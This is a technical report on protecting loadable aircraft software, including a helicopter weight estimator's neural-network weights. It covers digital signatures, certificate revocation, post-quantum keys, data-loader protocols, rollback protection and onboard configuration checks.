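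ARINC's *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2025), the second revision of ARINC 835, appeared on 2 December 2025, and the revised ARINC 827 followed a day later. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2024), the plan was for ARINC 835 to include the signed crate as a third signature method and take over all signature details from ARINC 827, which would define signed and unsigned crates. The revised ARINC 835 applies to any means of transport and encourages standardisation, but it still documents solutions from several manufacturers. ARINC's *Aircraft Ground System Software Distribution and Reception* (2025), a new document published the same week, is meant to standardise delivery from manufacturers to airlines and maintenance firms.

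Merging the methods would be expensive. Gould and colleagues estimate that aircraft software costs about five times as much to develop as ordinary ground software, and a manufacturer would have to retest and recertify the change for each aircraft model. Airlines need months to update a fleet, so their ground tools would have to support both the old and new methods during that time.

### Receipt, storage and the last check

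The Aerospace Industries Association recommends that whoever delivers the software sign it and that each company verify the signature on receipt. Companies can add checks at other points, but someone must always verify the signature just before loading. This last check matters most because it covers the entire journey. The earlier checks help locate a problem. If the estimator's weights pass the signature check when they enter the airline's store but fail it in the loader, the change happened between the two.

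Aviation Week's *Safety Measures To Secure Field-Loadable Software* describes how some airlines handle software between the supplier and the aircraft. KLM distributes software electronically in 95% of cases, from servers with strict access control to portable loaders or directly to aircraft. Delta authenticates incoming software, encrypts it and keeps it in a "software vault" behind gates, badges and individual logins. Encryption makes it harder for a thief to study the software or, in the case of a model, to run an exact copy, which anyone with the weights and the network's description could do. The software still needs a signature, because encryption does not show who produced it.

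A loader made by MBS Electronic Systems performs two of the checks automatically, as a consultant for the company explains in Aerospace Innovations' *Data transfer security*. When a new part arrives, the loader verifies the crate's certificate. If the certificate is valid, the loader stores the part; otherwise, it rejects the part and logs the event. It verifies the certificate again when a mechanic selects the part, and blocks loading if that check fails.

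The aircraft must also be set up to accept either the airline's signature or the suppliers' signatures. In the first arrangement, the airline verifies the supplier's signature and replaces it with its own. The aircraft then has to verify only the airline's signature, but anyone who controls the airline's signing system can get any file accepted. In the second, the supplier's signature stays on the part until it reaches the aircraft, which must be able to verify the certificates of all its suppliers. It can do so through a public key infrastructure, a system of authorities that issue and check certificates, or with certificates that the airline has loaded in advance.

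Robinson and colleagues compared the four combinations:

| Signature and certificate check on the aircraft | Works without a network | Copes with many suppliers | Limits the burden on the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signature, certificate infrastructure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's signature, preloaded certificates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Airline's signature, certificate infrastructure | No | Yes | No |
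| Airline's signature, preloaded certificates | Yes | Yes, if the airline checks the suppliers on the ground | No |

Preloading certificates becomes laborious as the number of aircraft and suppliers grows. An airline with 100 aircraft and 40 suppliers would have to keep 4,000 certificates up to date, and if one supplier changed its key, the airline would have to update all 100 aircraft.

The burden in the last column comes mostly from security evaluation. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. Robinson and colleagues called for level 6, which requires partly mathematical proof of the design, for systems that protect the most critical parts. An airline that replaces suppliers' signatures would need to bring its own signing system up to that level. (In another paper from the same year, the group set the minimum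 for such parts at level 4.)

The group proposed a compromise in which the supplier signs every part and the airline adds a second signature. The aircraft always verifies the airline's signature, and for safety-critical parts it also verifies the supplier's. If no network is available, it verifies only the airline's, using a preloaded certificate. This fallback weakens the scheme because anyone who can interrupt the connection can also prevent the supplier check. Gould and colleagues likewise recommend that companies append their signatures instead of replacing earlier ones, so evidence of each handover stays with the part.

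### Certificates and their cancellation

Before an authority issues a certificate, someone has to verify the applicant's identity. ATA Spec 42, maintained by a working group linked to the trade association Airlines for America, is the aviation industry's guidance on managing such digital identities. ARINC 842, *Guidance for Usage of Digital Certificates*, covers managing keys throughout their life. The Aerospace Industries Association reported in 2024 that the next update of Spec 42 would extend its recommendations on credential strength to signatures for all aircraft software and add a way for organisations to assess their compliance.

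Suppliers and airlines often have their own certificate authorities, which must recognise one another. If ten authorities certify each other directly, each issues nine certificates, for a total of 90. A bridge authority reduces the number to 20, because each of the ten certifies only the bridge and receives one certificate in return. A common root authority above all ten would be simpler still, but Robinson and colleagues note that everyone would have to replace the root certificates already installed in their equipment and hand over control to an outside body.

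An authority must also be able to cancel a certificate, for example if someone steals the matching key. It can publish a revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of cancelled certificates. A loader downloads the list and can use it offline until it expires, typically after a day or a week. Alternatively, the loader or aircraft can check a certificate's status with a server each time it uses the certificate. This gives more current information, but the aircraft must be online, and every extra connection exposes it to attack. Robinson and colleagues consider the difference in how current the information is marginal in practice.

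How long a loader could keep accepting parts signed with a stolen key depends on how long its list of cancelled certificates remains valid. If a loader downloads a seven-day list on Sunday and the certificate authority cancels a supplier's certificate on Monday, the loader could accept parts signed with the stolen key for six more days. The Aerospace Industries Association lets users of the loaders, such as airlines, decide how old a list may be. Carillon, which sells certificate software, advertises a validation method that lets an aircraft open a crate and install the contents without contacting the ground again. This is convenient at a remote airport, but the aircraft would not learn of a certificate cancelled since the last contact.

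Revoking a certificate is a poor way to withdraw one bad model, because it invalidates every part signed with the same key. If the supplier revoked its certificate to withdraw version 3 of the weights, it would also invalidate version 4.

### Signatures on parts that outlive their certificates

Certificates often expire within a few years, but an aircraft may carry the same software part for much longer. A timestamp can let a verifier accept a signature after its certificate has expired. A trusted service signs the part's fingerprint together with the current time, which proves that the signature existed before the certificate expired. The verifier then checks whether the certificate was valid at that time. The Aerospace Industries Association says loaders may not have to check expiry explicitly if companies use the timestamps in ARINC 835. Otherwise, someone must renew the signatures, and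 the association recommends managing this through a programme like the one in Spec 42.

Robinson and colleagues assume that verifiers will reject expired certificates, so authorities can drop those certificates from their revocation lists. Timestamps break this assumption because they let a loader accept an expired certificate. An airline that uses timestamps therefore needs to keep the old lists, or it could accept a part whose certificate was revoked before it expired.

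Parts already on the aircraft raise the same problem, and reloading them all to refresh their signatures would be tedious. A US patent application, *Alternate Parts Signature List File*, proposes sending only the signatures. The ground system collects new signatures for a set of parts in one file, signs the file, packs it in a crate and signs the crate. The aircraft receives it like any other software part and replaces the old signatures without changing the parts.

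### When a check fails

A check may fail because someone has tampered with the part, a transfer was interrupted, a certificate expired or the loader has an old revocation list. In each case, the safe immediate response is for the loader to neither store nor install the part. The Aerospace Industries Association states this explicitly for revoked certificates and wants maintenance manuals to include instructions for staff on what to do when a signature check fails.

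A fresh copy from the supplier fixes a broken transfer, and a new signature fixes an expired one. If the fingerprint still does not match, or the authority has revoked the certificate, the airline should isolate the part, preserve the logs and contact the supplier. Robinson and colleagues require the same certificate check for parts that arrive on physical media, so switching to a CD does not avoid it.

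Pen Test Partners' *Aviation Cyber Security* says that mechanics can easily overlook an expired certificate during a busy maintenance check, and that there has to be a way to bypass it or the aircraft does not fly. However, a bypass that ignores every certificate error would also let in a forged part. A safer bypass would apply only to expired certificates, still require a matching fingerprint, and need approval from someone other than the mechanic. If the new weights are only an improvement and the old version is still approved, the airline can leave the old version installed and resolve the certificate problem later.

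### The move to signed software

The Aerospace Industries Association recommended a transition in four phases, which may overlap:

1. Suppliers sign the software they distribute, using any of the three methods.
2. Airlines and workshops switch to secure data loaders that comply with ARINC 645-1.
3. Companies sign older software that is already in service before anyone loads it again.
4. Owners retire their remaining standard loaders and erase the software and data on them.

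The association recommended a timeframe for completing each phase but set no exact compliance dates for the change of loaders, which it wanted "as soon as plausible". Two years earlier, Gould and colleagues had suggested that authorities make the standards binding once 80% of the industry followed them voluntarily or after a fixed period, such as five years. Five years from their report was February 2025.

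Evidence of progress since then comes mostly from individual companies. Collins Aerospace says it can deliver software parts in signed crates. In its December 2024 report, the Aerospace Industries Association noted that aircraft manufacturers were promoting signatures through their supply contracts and argued that it was time to require them across the industry, which suggests that some suppliers still did not sign their parts. In an interview with Aerospace Innovations, engineer Dmitrijs Terentjevs estimated that 95% of the people who deal with data loading do not understand the risks. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that secure equipment alone will not be enough.

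The association left open whether a signing rule should cover data items, configuration files and databases. The developers of the weight estimator classify its neural network's weights as a parameter data item, so a rule limited to executable software could require a signature on the code that runs the network but not on the weights that determine its output.

### Keys for aircraft that fly for decades

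An aircraft designed today may still be flying when its signature algorithm is no longer safe. In July 2007, Robinson and colleagues considered RSA with 2,048-bit keys and the SHA-256 hash robust, but warned that this might change soon. The security of RSA signatures depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. An attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do this quickly, work out the private key from the public one, and sign forged weights in the supplier's name. A loader that trusts the key could not distinguish them from genuine weights.

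Post-quantum signatures rely on problems that no known quantum method solves efficiently. The US standards institute NIST published one such scheme, ML-DSA, in 2024. Spec 42 gained an appendix on post-quantum cryptography the same year. The Aerospace Industries Association reported plans to add guidance on listing the cryptography in each product, so that companies know what to replace.

El-Hadedy and Hwu (2026), in *WEPWAWET-CORE*, measured how long the signature scheme ML-DSA takes on flight hardware. They put its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, on a programmable chip that generates the private key and prevents the main processor from accessing it. To sign, the chip produces a candidate signature with fresh random values, discards it if it might reveal something about the key, and tries again. Signing took 4.49 attempts on average at 1.46 milliseconds each, or about 6.6 milliseconds per signature.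 The main processor was busy for only 0.53 milliseconds of that time. Verification doesn't require repeated attempts and took 0.7 milliseconds.

Optimised software on the same device was faster, taking 1.1 milliseconds to sign and 0.4 to verify, so the hardware's benefits are that it protects the key better and reduces the load on the processor. In a test under a simulated satellite workload, two units verified all 3,575 commands they received from each other, and the attitude control task never missed a deadline. However, an intruder who controls the processor can still make the chip sign a message.

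El-Hadedy and Hwu built their design for small satellites that exchange commands, and software loading is much less demanding. The supplier signs on the ground, where a few milliseconds do not matter, and the aircraft only has to verify a signature when it loads or checks a part. Hashing a large part takes extra time, but RSA requires that too. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA-2048, but that is still negligible beside the 4.76 MiB of networks and tables in the collision-avoidance example. Neither speed nor size is a serious obstacle, and the main difficulty is replacing the verification software and trusted keys in certified equipment.

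That equipment should be able to change algorithms because signature schemes are sometimes broken. In 2022, the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's search for post-quantum signatures. Recovering a private key at the lowest security level took about a weekend on a laptop, and NIST left Rainbow out of the schemes it selected that year. The attack does not work on ML-DSA, because Rainbow relies on equations in many variables and ML-DSA on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. But Rainbow had been public since 2005 and in NIST's process since 2017 before it was broken, so a newly standardised scheme could also have an undiscovered flaw.

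RSA keys also become weaker as factoring improves. By February 2020, researchers had factored RSA-250, a challenge number with 250 decimal digits (829 bits). This does not break 2,048-bit keys, because by the usual estimate for the best established method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 200 billion times as much work as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes only about 200 times as much, so an airline that still relies on keys of that size should replace them now. That estimate would no longer hold if someone found a fundamentally faster method.

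One precaution is to use an old and a new algorithm together. Varner, Zaeske and colleagues (2025), in *Agile, post-quantum secure cryptography in avionics*, ran quantum-resistant algorithms alongside established ones in a separate software partition for encrypted communication. A software part could likewise carry both an RSA and an ML-DSA signature. If the loader required both to be valid, a forger would have to break both schemes.

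The update that lets an aircraft verify a new kind of signature is itself a software part, and the aircraft will check it with the old algorithm. The airline therefore has to install it before that algorithm is broken. After that, a forger could sign a false update that the aircraft would accept, so the airline would need another trusted way to deliver the new keys, such as replacing the equipment or reloading it in a secure workshop.

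## How do the data loader and the maintenance interface control what gets installed?

Once the signed weights for the helicopter estimator are in the airline's parts library, a mechanic has to transfer them to the right computer. The transfer involves two programs, one in the data loader and one in the receiving unit. They often come from different companies and decades, and the protection depends on which checks each one performs.

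Mechanics use the maintenance interface at least 13 times a year, because airlines must renew navigation databases every 28 days. Aerospace Innovations' *Secure Data Loading Systems* gives these renewals as the most common reason for loading. Mechanics also use the interface after replacing a box, because the software in a spare may not match the aircraft's baseline. A portable loader, which may be a purpose-built device or a laptop, can serve many aircraft. An airborne loader stays in one aircraft, so it is available at airports that have no portable one.

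### One loading session

ARINC 615A is the standard for loading over Ethernet, the ordinary wired computer network. Hrbek (2018), in *Data Loader for Complex Testing of On-Board Systems*, built a loader for it at Honeywell and described the planned receiving software of the Aspire 400, a satellite communication unit. If the estimator's computer worked the same way, a mechanic would load version 4 of the weights as follows:

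1. The mechanic connects the loader while the aircraft is on the ground with a stable power supply. A recent loader has already verified the part's signature.
2. The mechanic puts the equipment into maintenance mode, typically with a switch or a cockpit menu. Some units restart into a separate loading program, either now or when the upload begins.
3. The loader broadcasts a request for identification. Each compatible unit replies with its hardware identifier, type, position, name and manufacturer. The loader lists the units that reply within three seconds, and the mechanic selects one.
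4. The loader reads a file from the unit that opens the upload, then sends it a list of parts. The unit fetches the header of each part and can compare the hardware types listed there with its own.
5. The unit fetches the data files block by block and acknowledges each block. It also sends regular status files, which show that it is still working. The mechanic can abort at any time.
6. The unit calculates the checksums and compares them with those in the header. In Honeywell's design, it verifies the package before separate installer programs write the contents to permanent memory, and validates the result afterwards.
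7. The unit restarts with the new weights.
8. The unit reports success or an error. The mechanic reads back the installed part numbers and compares them with the work order.

Because the unit fetches the files itself, it can reject an unsuitable part after reading only the header, before erasing anything. However, the hardware comparison can't distinguish between two helicopter variants that use the same computer, so weights for the wrong variant will pass unless the computer also checks the variant in the part's manifest.

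The part number contains two check characters, calculated from the others, that would reveal most typing errors. But according to Hrbek, loaders should not check the part number's format, so that they remain compatible with older parts. The airline's own records system therefore has to catch a mistyped number.

### What ARINC 615 and ARINC 615A check

The older protocol, ARINC 615, dates from the time of floppy disks. ARINC's *Airborne Computer High Speed Data Loader* (2002) still specifies floppy disks. It also specifies ARINC 429, an aircraft data line that carries 32-bit words in one direction, so the loader and the unit need a separate line for each direction.

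| | ARINC 615 | ARINC 615A |
|---|---|---|
| Usual source of the files | 3.5-inch floppy disks | USB sticks, CDs, DVDs or a network |
| Connection | ARINC 429, at up to 100 kilobits per second | Ethernet or a related aircraft network |
| Selecting the unit | On many aircraft, the mechanic turns a selector switch | Units identify themselves and the mechanic picks one |
| Detecting transfer errors | One parity bit per word and a checksum at the end | Acknowledged blocks and status files, plus the network's own checksums |
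| Proof of who produced the part | None | None |
| Proof of which loader is connected | None | None |

A parity bit makes the number of ones in a word odd or even, whichever was agreed in advance. It reveals one flipped bit but misses two in the same word, so ARINC 615 also needs the final checksum. Neither check stops a deliberate forger. The last two rows follow Hrbek's description of the protocols, which covers the third version of ARINC 615A, from 2007. ARINC's *Software Data Loader Using Ethernet Interface* (2023) is the fourth version.

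The older protocol is also too slow for a large model. In the collision-avoidance example, the climb-and-descent networks and tables take up 222.83 MiB. At 100 kilobits per second, they would take more than five hours to load, even if every bit carried data. They would also fill 159 floppy disks. The weights of a small network would not cause these problems.

ARINC 615 describes loading from the loader's side. ARINC's *Guidance for Target Hardware Design, Part 1, Airborne High Speed Data Loader* (2016) later restated the requirements from the receiving unit's side. TechSAT sells suppliers a software package for the receiving unit that handles the restart or mode change, calculates the checksums, retries failed files and manages an abort.

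### What ARINC 645-1 adds to the loader

Because the loading protocols do not authenticate anything, the industry strengthened the loader. ARINC's *Common Terminology and Functions for Software Distribution and Loading* (2021), known as ARINC 645-1, explains which standard applies in which situation and how to use integrity checks. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, it also requires portable and airborne loaders to resist tampering, be able to verify signatures on parts before storing and loading them, and keep security logs.

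Hardening a loader against tampering starts with its own software. The loaders that MBS Electronic Systems described to Aerospace Innovations use secure boot, in which each program verifies the next one before running it, so the device does not start if someone has modified the system image. The company also restricts the devices to loading and allows no local administrator access. Another manufacturer, AIT, encrypts the stored parts and keeps the keys in a security chip on the loader's motherboard, so a thief who removes the storage drive cannot read the files. A general-purpose Windows laptop is harder to protect because the airline must keep the hardware, operating system and loading application up to date and compatible with one another.

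The Aerospace Industries Association wants airlines to review the data loader's logs for signs of tampering, unauthorised access attempts, and applications that someone has added to or extracted from the loader. An intruder who controls the loader might falsify its log, so the airline should regularly copy the entries to a separate server.

Securing a portable loader also depends on controlling who handles it. Aviation Week reports that Delta's staff check loaders out and back in, change the default passwords and apply seals that show whether anyone has opened the case.

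The standards are still changing. ARINC's *Common Terminology and Functions for Software Distribution and Loading* (2025) has the same title as ARINC 645-1 but a new number, ARINC 649. The Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) describes work on a revision, ARINC 645-2. The committee agreed that only software parts go onto the aircraft and that crates are just for distribution.

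### When only the loader checks the signature

A secure loader protects the aircraft only if the mechanic uses it. KLM's Donald van Tongeren told Aviation Week that newer aircraft such as the A350 and 787 can recognise the loader, but that most aircraft can't. Those aircraft accept any device that follows the protocol. Thomas Nicholls of MBS told Aerospace Innovations that many airborne systems lack the technology to check signatures.

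The difference becomes clear if someone tampers with the estimator's weights at various points and recalculates the checksums:

| Event | Only the loader verifies the signature | The receiving unit verifies it too |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights in the airline's library | Detected | Detected |
| Someone alters them in the loader after its check | Missed | Detected |
| Someone connects a different loader that makes no check | Missed | Detected |
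| A workshop loads altered weights into a spare unit with old equipment | Missed | Detected |
| The supplier signs the wrong weights | Missed | Missed |

In newer shared avionics computers, the onboard equipment verifies the manufacturer's signature before it installs or activates the software. According to ILS Stuttgart's *Migration by Example*, this relies on correct verification code, protected root keys and controlled maintenance procedures.

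Adding signature checks to an existing unit means changing its certified software and finding room for the keys and the new code. Gould and colleagues conclude that older aircraft without an onboard loader can reasonably achieve end-to-end protection only if the portable loader is secure. For newer designs, they propose mutual authentication, in which the loader would confirm it is connected to the correct aircraft and the aircraft would confirm that the airline had authorised the loader. The parts server would also serve only authorised loaders. This would block an unauthorised laptop, but an authorised loader could still deliver an altered file, so the unit should verify the part as well.

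Different types of loadable part need different signature rules. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (2022) distinguishes operational software and databases from airline modifiable information, which the airline produces to customise, for example, cockpit display pages. A unit has to accept the airline's signature on airline modifiable information, but if it accepted that signature on any file, anyone with the airline's key could also install new model weights.

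### Keeping the maintenance interface apart

The maintenance interface can replace a unit's software, while the normal flight connections only exchange data with the unit. Engineers therefore protect the interface with several barriers, each of which works only under certain conditions.

The need for **physical access** is the oldest barrier. On early equipment, a mechanic had to reach each box. Later aircraft gained a central connector and a selector switch, which saves time but lets one person load many units from one place. This barrier works only if unauthorised people can't enter the cockpit or equipment bay, and wireless loading removes it. Van Tongeren warned that someone could start a wireless interaction from outside the airport. The Aerospace Industries Association reports that the committee responsible for ARINC 615A is nevertheless adding requirements for loading over Wi-Fi, at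 the request of a group that works on cabin systems.

**Ground-only interlocks** prevent loading in flight, which Gould and colleagues describe as a great safety hazard for any equipment at level D or above, including the weight estimator. An interlock might combine a landing-gear switch that detects the aircraft's weight with a second signal, such as engines off. It works only if these signals are correct and nobody can bypass it. A circuit that physically disables writing to memory gives stronger protection than a software check that an attacker may have altered.

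The ground-only rule works because airliners land at least once a day, so an update can wait. Gould and colleagues point out that the unpiloted Zephyr had already stayed airborne for two weeks by 2020. They call for research into how to update such aircraft safely in flight, which may eventually be necessary.

**Network domains** separate equipment by purpose. Usually, one domain controls the aircraft, another serves the airline's operations and a third serves passengers, with gateways that restrict traffic between them. The separation depends on the gateways having the correct rules and on no connection bypassing them. A portable loader can bypass them, because it may collect parts from the airline's office network and later connect to flight equipment. ARINC 664 Part 5, the standard that defines the domains, is moving to security zones, according to the Aerospace Industries Association.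 Zones generally group equipment by the protection it needs, so a loader could have its own zone.

**One-way links** let a flight computer send data without receiving any. An ARINC 429 line works this way, with one sender and up to 20 receivers. If a flight computer sent altitude to a cabin display over such a line, an intruder in the display could not use the line to send anything back. A loading session needs more than a single one-way link because the unit being loaded has to receive files and also send requests and acknowledgements. One-way links therefore suit equipment that never needs to load anything into the flight computer, and they protect it only if no second line runs in the other direction.

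**Separate privileges** limit what each user can do. AIM (2021) sells a loader program with distinct operations for reading a unit's configuration, uploading software and downloading data. Downloading comes in two forms, one of which uses a list of files prepared in advance. A technician who collects engine data doesn't need permission to upload, nor does a mechanic who installs weights need permission to copy them out. However, the equipment can only restrict operations by user if it can identify the user. If only the loader enforces the restriction, someone can bypass it by using another loader. A simpler solution is to leave out operations that nobody needs. ARINC 615A does not require units to support downloads, and Honeywell planned none for the Aspire 400.

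### Switching to the new version safely

A power cut during installation can leave a unit with neither the old nor the new software. In one factory procedure described by Hrbek, the unit receives a test program in working memory, erases a block of permanent memory and copies the program there. It changes the stored address from which it starts only after the copy is made. Until then, it can still start from the previous address if the software there is intact. But to save the new address, the unit erases and rewrites another block, and a power cut between those two steps could leave it without a start address.

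The usual way to avoid this is to have two storage banks and two copies of the record that selects between them. Suppose bank A holds version 3 of the weights and its selection record has sequence number 7. The loader writes version 4 to bank B, and the unit verifies it. The unit then writes a second record that selects bank B and contains sequence number 8 and a checksum. At startup, the unit uses the valid record with the highest sequence number.

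| When the power fails | What the unit finds at restart | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| While it is filling bank B | Record 7 selects bank A | Runs version 3, and the mechanic repeats the load |
| While it is writing record 8 | Record 8 has a wrong checksum | Uses record 7 and runs version 3 |
| After record 8, before the self-tests finish | Record 8 marks version 4 as on trial | Repeats the tests, and returns to version 3 if they fail |
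| After the self-tests pass | Record 8 marks version 4 as confirmed | Runs version 4 |

Each bank must contain the manifest and everything it lists, so that the unit never starts with new weights and old scaling. This doubles the storage, to about 446 MiB for the climb-and-descent networks and tables. The two banks keep files consistent only within one unit. If the power fails between updates to a helicopter's two computers, one will run version 3 and the other version 4, and the mechanic has to notice the difference before the flight.

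The trial should finish on the ground. If version 4 fails its tests and the unit returns to version 3 without reporting it, the maintenance record will be wrong. The unit shouldn't change versions in flight. If the weights fail a check then, it can mark the estimate invalid, and the crew can go back to the traditional pessimistic sum.

The patent *Systems and methods of software load verification* (2023) adds a check by a computer on the ground before the software is activated. A protected device in the aircraft records events during loading, such as memory writes, restarts and errors, and the time between them. It signs this record and the unit's configuration from before the load, and the aircraft sends both to the ground computer. That computer compares the record with one from a test system and replies with an approval or a command to disable the software. This could reveal that someone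 had chosen the part based on an outdated configuration, which a signature check would miss. However, the aircraft needs a connection, and the airline needs a rule for what happens if no reply arrives.

If both banks fail, the unit needs a recovery image, a small program that can start and accept a new load. One of the Aspire 400's circuit cards has a similar feature, a permanent loader program that can, after a restart, start a separate application that writes to the card's memory. The memory chip also holds the card's other applications, so a failed chip would still require a repair. A recovery image must perform the same signature and version checks as the normal software, or an attacker could damage both banks to bypass those checks. The image is safer without a model, since any model stored at the factory will eventually be out of date.

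### Refusing old versions

Two banks do not prevent a rollback attack, because the withdrawn version 3 still has a valid signature. A version counter addresses this. The supplier puts a security number in the signed part, and the unit stores the lowest number it will accept:

accept the part only if security number ≥ stored minimum

Suppose versions 3 and 4 have security numbers 1 and 2 respectively. After version 4 has passed its tests, the unit raises its minimum security number from 1 to 2 and rejects version 3 from then on. If it raised the minimum before the tests and version 4 then failed, it would have no acceptable version left. If version 5 only improves accuracy slightly, it can keep security number 2, so the airline can still return to version 4. Returning to version 3 would require a separately authorised exception.

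The counter must be stored where software can raise it but not lower it, such as in a security chip. Each computer has its own counter, so if a mechanic installs a spare that has been on a shelf since before version 4, the spare still has a minimum version of 1 and accepts version 3. The airline therefore also has to compare the installed version with the aircraft's baseline after every replacement.

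*Design and Implementation of a Secure Software Patching Mechanism* (D'Addio, 2025) describes a related technique for updating a module of Space Rider, the European Space Agency's reusable spacecraft. The module checks a counter so that nobody can record a valid update and send it again. A counter suits a direct link between one ground station and one spacecraft, but aircraft suppliers send the same part to many operators, sometimes on disk. A count of messages would therefore differ from aircraft to aircraft, while a version number can be the same for all. The spacecraft also uses AES-GCM, which encrypts and authenticates with one shared secret key. In a fleet, anyone who extracted that key from one unit could forge updates for every unit that used it, a risk that digital signatures avoid.

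### What aviation could take from Uptane

The car industry has a more complete framework for the same problem, called Uptane, which researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute introduced in 2016. They assumed that attackers would eventually break into a server or steal a key, so they divided the signing authority to limit the damage.

Uptane uses two repositories. The image repository lists all the software that the car manufacturer and its suppliers have released, and they keep the most important signing keys offline. The director repository decides which software a particular car should install, and its keys are online so that it can answer each car. Each repository divides its signatures among four roles:

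| Role | What it signs | What a thief with only this role's keys could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all the roles | Replace the other keys |
| Targets | The hash and length of each file | Prepare a false entry, but not publish it |
| Snapshot | The list of current metadata versions | Prepare an outdated list, but not publish it |
| Timestamp | The latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Hide new releases by repeating the current state |

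A car's main update computer accepts a file only if both repositories give the same hash for it. An intruder who controls the director can therefore get a car to accept the wrong genuine file, but not a forged one. Release counters can block old versions. Simpler units may use partial verification, checking only the director's signature and relying on the main computer for the rest.

For the weight estimator, the supplier would sign version 4 in the image repository, and the airline would act as director and assign it to particular helicopters. Several things would have to change:

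- A server may choose a car's software automatically, but an aircraft has to match its approved baseline. The director should sign only combinations that the airline's engineers have released for that aircraft, including the weights' manifest.
- Timestamps with a short expiry date assume frequent connections. If they expired after a day, a helicopter at a remote base could not accept a perfectly good part on the second day. A longer period gives an attacker more time to hide a new release.
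- A car's main update computer stays in the car and remembers earlier versions. A portable loader moves between aircraft, so the aircraft itself must store the counters and the latest metadata.
- A car can install an update overnight while parked. An aircraft needs an interlock, a mechanic to supervise the load and an entry in the maintenance record.
- Many existing units cannot verify even one signature. New units would need verification software developed to a suitable assurance level, which makes partial verification attractive but leaves more to the loader.

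Uptane also requires each unit to sign a report of its installed software, and the car sends these reports to the director. An airline could use such reports to find a helicopter with version 3 in one computer and version 4 in the other, or one where a spare computer reintroduced an old version.

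## How does the aircraft check that it holds and runs the approved model?

A successful loading session shows that the approved weights reached the computer once. Before a flight, the computer must still hold the version the airline approved for this aircraft, and the copy in working memory must match the copy in storage. Either condition can fail without any visible sign.

### Wrong software in service

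In 2009, Airbus introduced loadable software for the A320's flight control and automatic flight computers. Mechanics could no longer tell a computer's version from its label, because identical boxes could contain different software. According to Airbus' *A320 Family Aircraft configuration*, some airlines then installed units with the wrong software. Some mechanics trusted the workshop that had supplied the spare, others looked only at the hardware label out of habit, and some airlines' spare-parts systems had no room for a second part number. In every case, no one had compared the software part number on the unit's identification page in the cockpit with the one on the disk.

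The consequences of running outdated software could stay hidden for years. A320s with the newer curved wingtips need software that limits the load on the wing. With older software, the wing would bear loads that nobody had studied, and fatigue would accumulate unnoticed. Older software in another computer would lack a runway overrun protection that the pilots still relied on. Airbus worked out some of these effects by analysis alone, since nobody tests unapproved combinations. An outdated learned model would be just as hard to notice, because the unit would start normally and produce believable outputs.

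### The signed configuration store

Comparing part numbers by eye also takes longer as aircraft carry more software. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports in *Loadable software management configuration control* that older Boeing 737s and A320s have about 30 pieces of software, few enough to track on a sheet of paper. A Boeing 787 can have 500, installed in 800 to 900 locations.

Angus and Walker (2015), in *Aircraft Configuration and Software Part Management Using a Configuration Software Part*, proposed putting the list of approved parts in a separate software part. A processor on the aircraft reads the list to identify which parts belong on the aircraft. Boeing owns the patent application, which describes the design but doesn't show that any aircraft uses it.

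A signed configuration store develops this idea into a protected record that other checks can rely on. For a helicopter with the weight estimator, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number of the helicopter and version number of the list |
| Unit | Position of the computer and its permitted hardware part numbers |
| Software | Part numbers of the inference code, version 4 of the weights and the manifest |
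| Hashes | Hash of the code and of the manifest, which contains the hashes of the model's other files |
| Oldest acceptable version | Security number 2, which excludes version 3 |
| Permitted fallback | None, or a named earlier combination |
| Signatures | Helicopter manufacturer and airline |

Nobody should be able to edit individual entries on the aircraft. The airline's engineers prepare a complete new list on the ground, and a second person reviews it before the airline signs it. A mechanic can install the list through the maintenance interface but has no key to alter it, and the flight software can only read it. The drawback is that every change of part requires a new list. The unit should also activate the new weights and the new list together, because a power cut between the two steps would leave it with a correct file that fails the check against the old list.

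The list also has to belong to the right aircraft. A list that names only the helicopter type could serve the whole fleet, but it could not record that one helicopter still has an older computer. If the list names a serial number, the helicopter needs an independent source for its own number, such as a memory chip fixed to the airframe, because a unit that took the number from the list would accept a list copied from any other helicopter. The manufacturer could sign one list of approved combinations for the type, and the airline could sign a short list for each helicopter that identifies one of those combinations. Both lists need version counters, or someone could reinstall an old list along with the old weights approved in it.

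### Comparing the list with the aircraft

Baseline verification means comparing what is installed or running with the approved baseline, traditionally by part number. "Aircraft controlled software" has its own part number, which staff can verify electronically on board, according to GlobalSpec's *Guidance for the Management of Field Loadable Software* (2022), a summary of an ARINC standard. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), certification inspectors confirm the integrity checks and software part numbers in the unit before official tests. Before a test flight, they also confirm that the correct version is loaded and will start.

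With a configuration store, a computer can request the part number and hash from each unit and compare both with the list:

| Reply from the unit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Right part number, right hash | The approved file is installed |
| Right part number, wrong hash | Someone altered the file, a fault damaged it, or it has another file's label |
| Old part number with its own correct hash | The airline missed an update or fitted an old spare |
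| Part number not on the list | The mechanic chose the wrong part, or the list is out of date |
| No hash | The unit has failed or is too old to calculate one |

Comparing part numbers alone would miss the second case, because a part number is only a label stored with the file. The hash reveals the difference if the unit recalculates it for each check. A unit that repeated a hash saved during loading would still report the expected value after the file had changed.

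An intruder who controlled the unit's software could also make it send whatever answer the list requires. Robinson and colleagues anticipated false reports and included correct status reporting in their security requirements. Whether a reply can be trusted depends on the program that produced it, and therefore on how the unit started.

### From the root of trust to the model

At power-up, the unit can use secure boot, as some data loaders do. For a unit with a model, the chain has five steps:

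1. Permanent code in the processor chip verifies the boot code. It uses a public key whose hash the manufacturer has fixed in memory that can be written only once.
2. The boot code prepares the memory and verifies the operating system.
3. The operating system verifies the inference code and the other programs before it starts them.
4. The inference code, or a loader acting for it, verifies the signatures on the configuration store and the manifest. It then compares the hashes of the weights, scaling, domain limits and any correction table with the manifest.
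5. The unit runs the model on a few test inputs and compares the results with stored answers.

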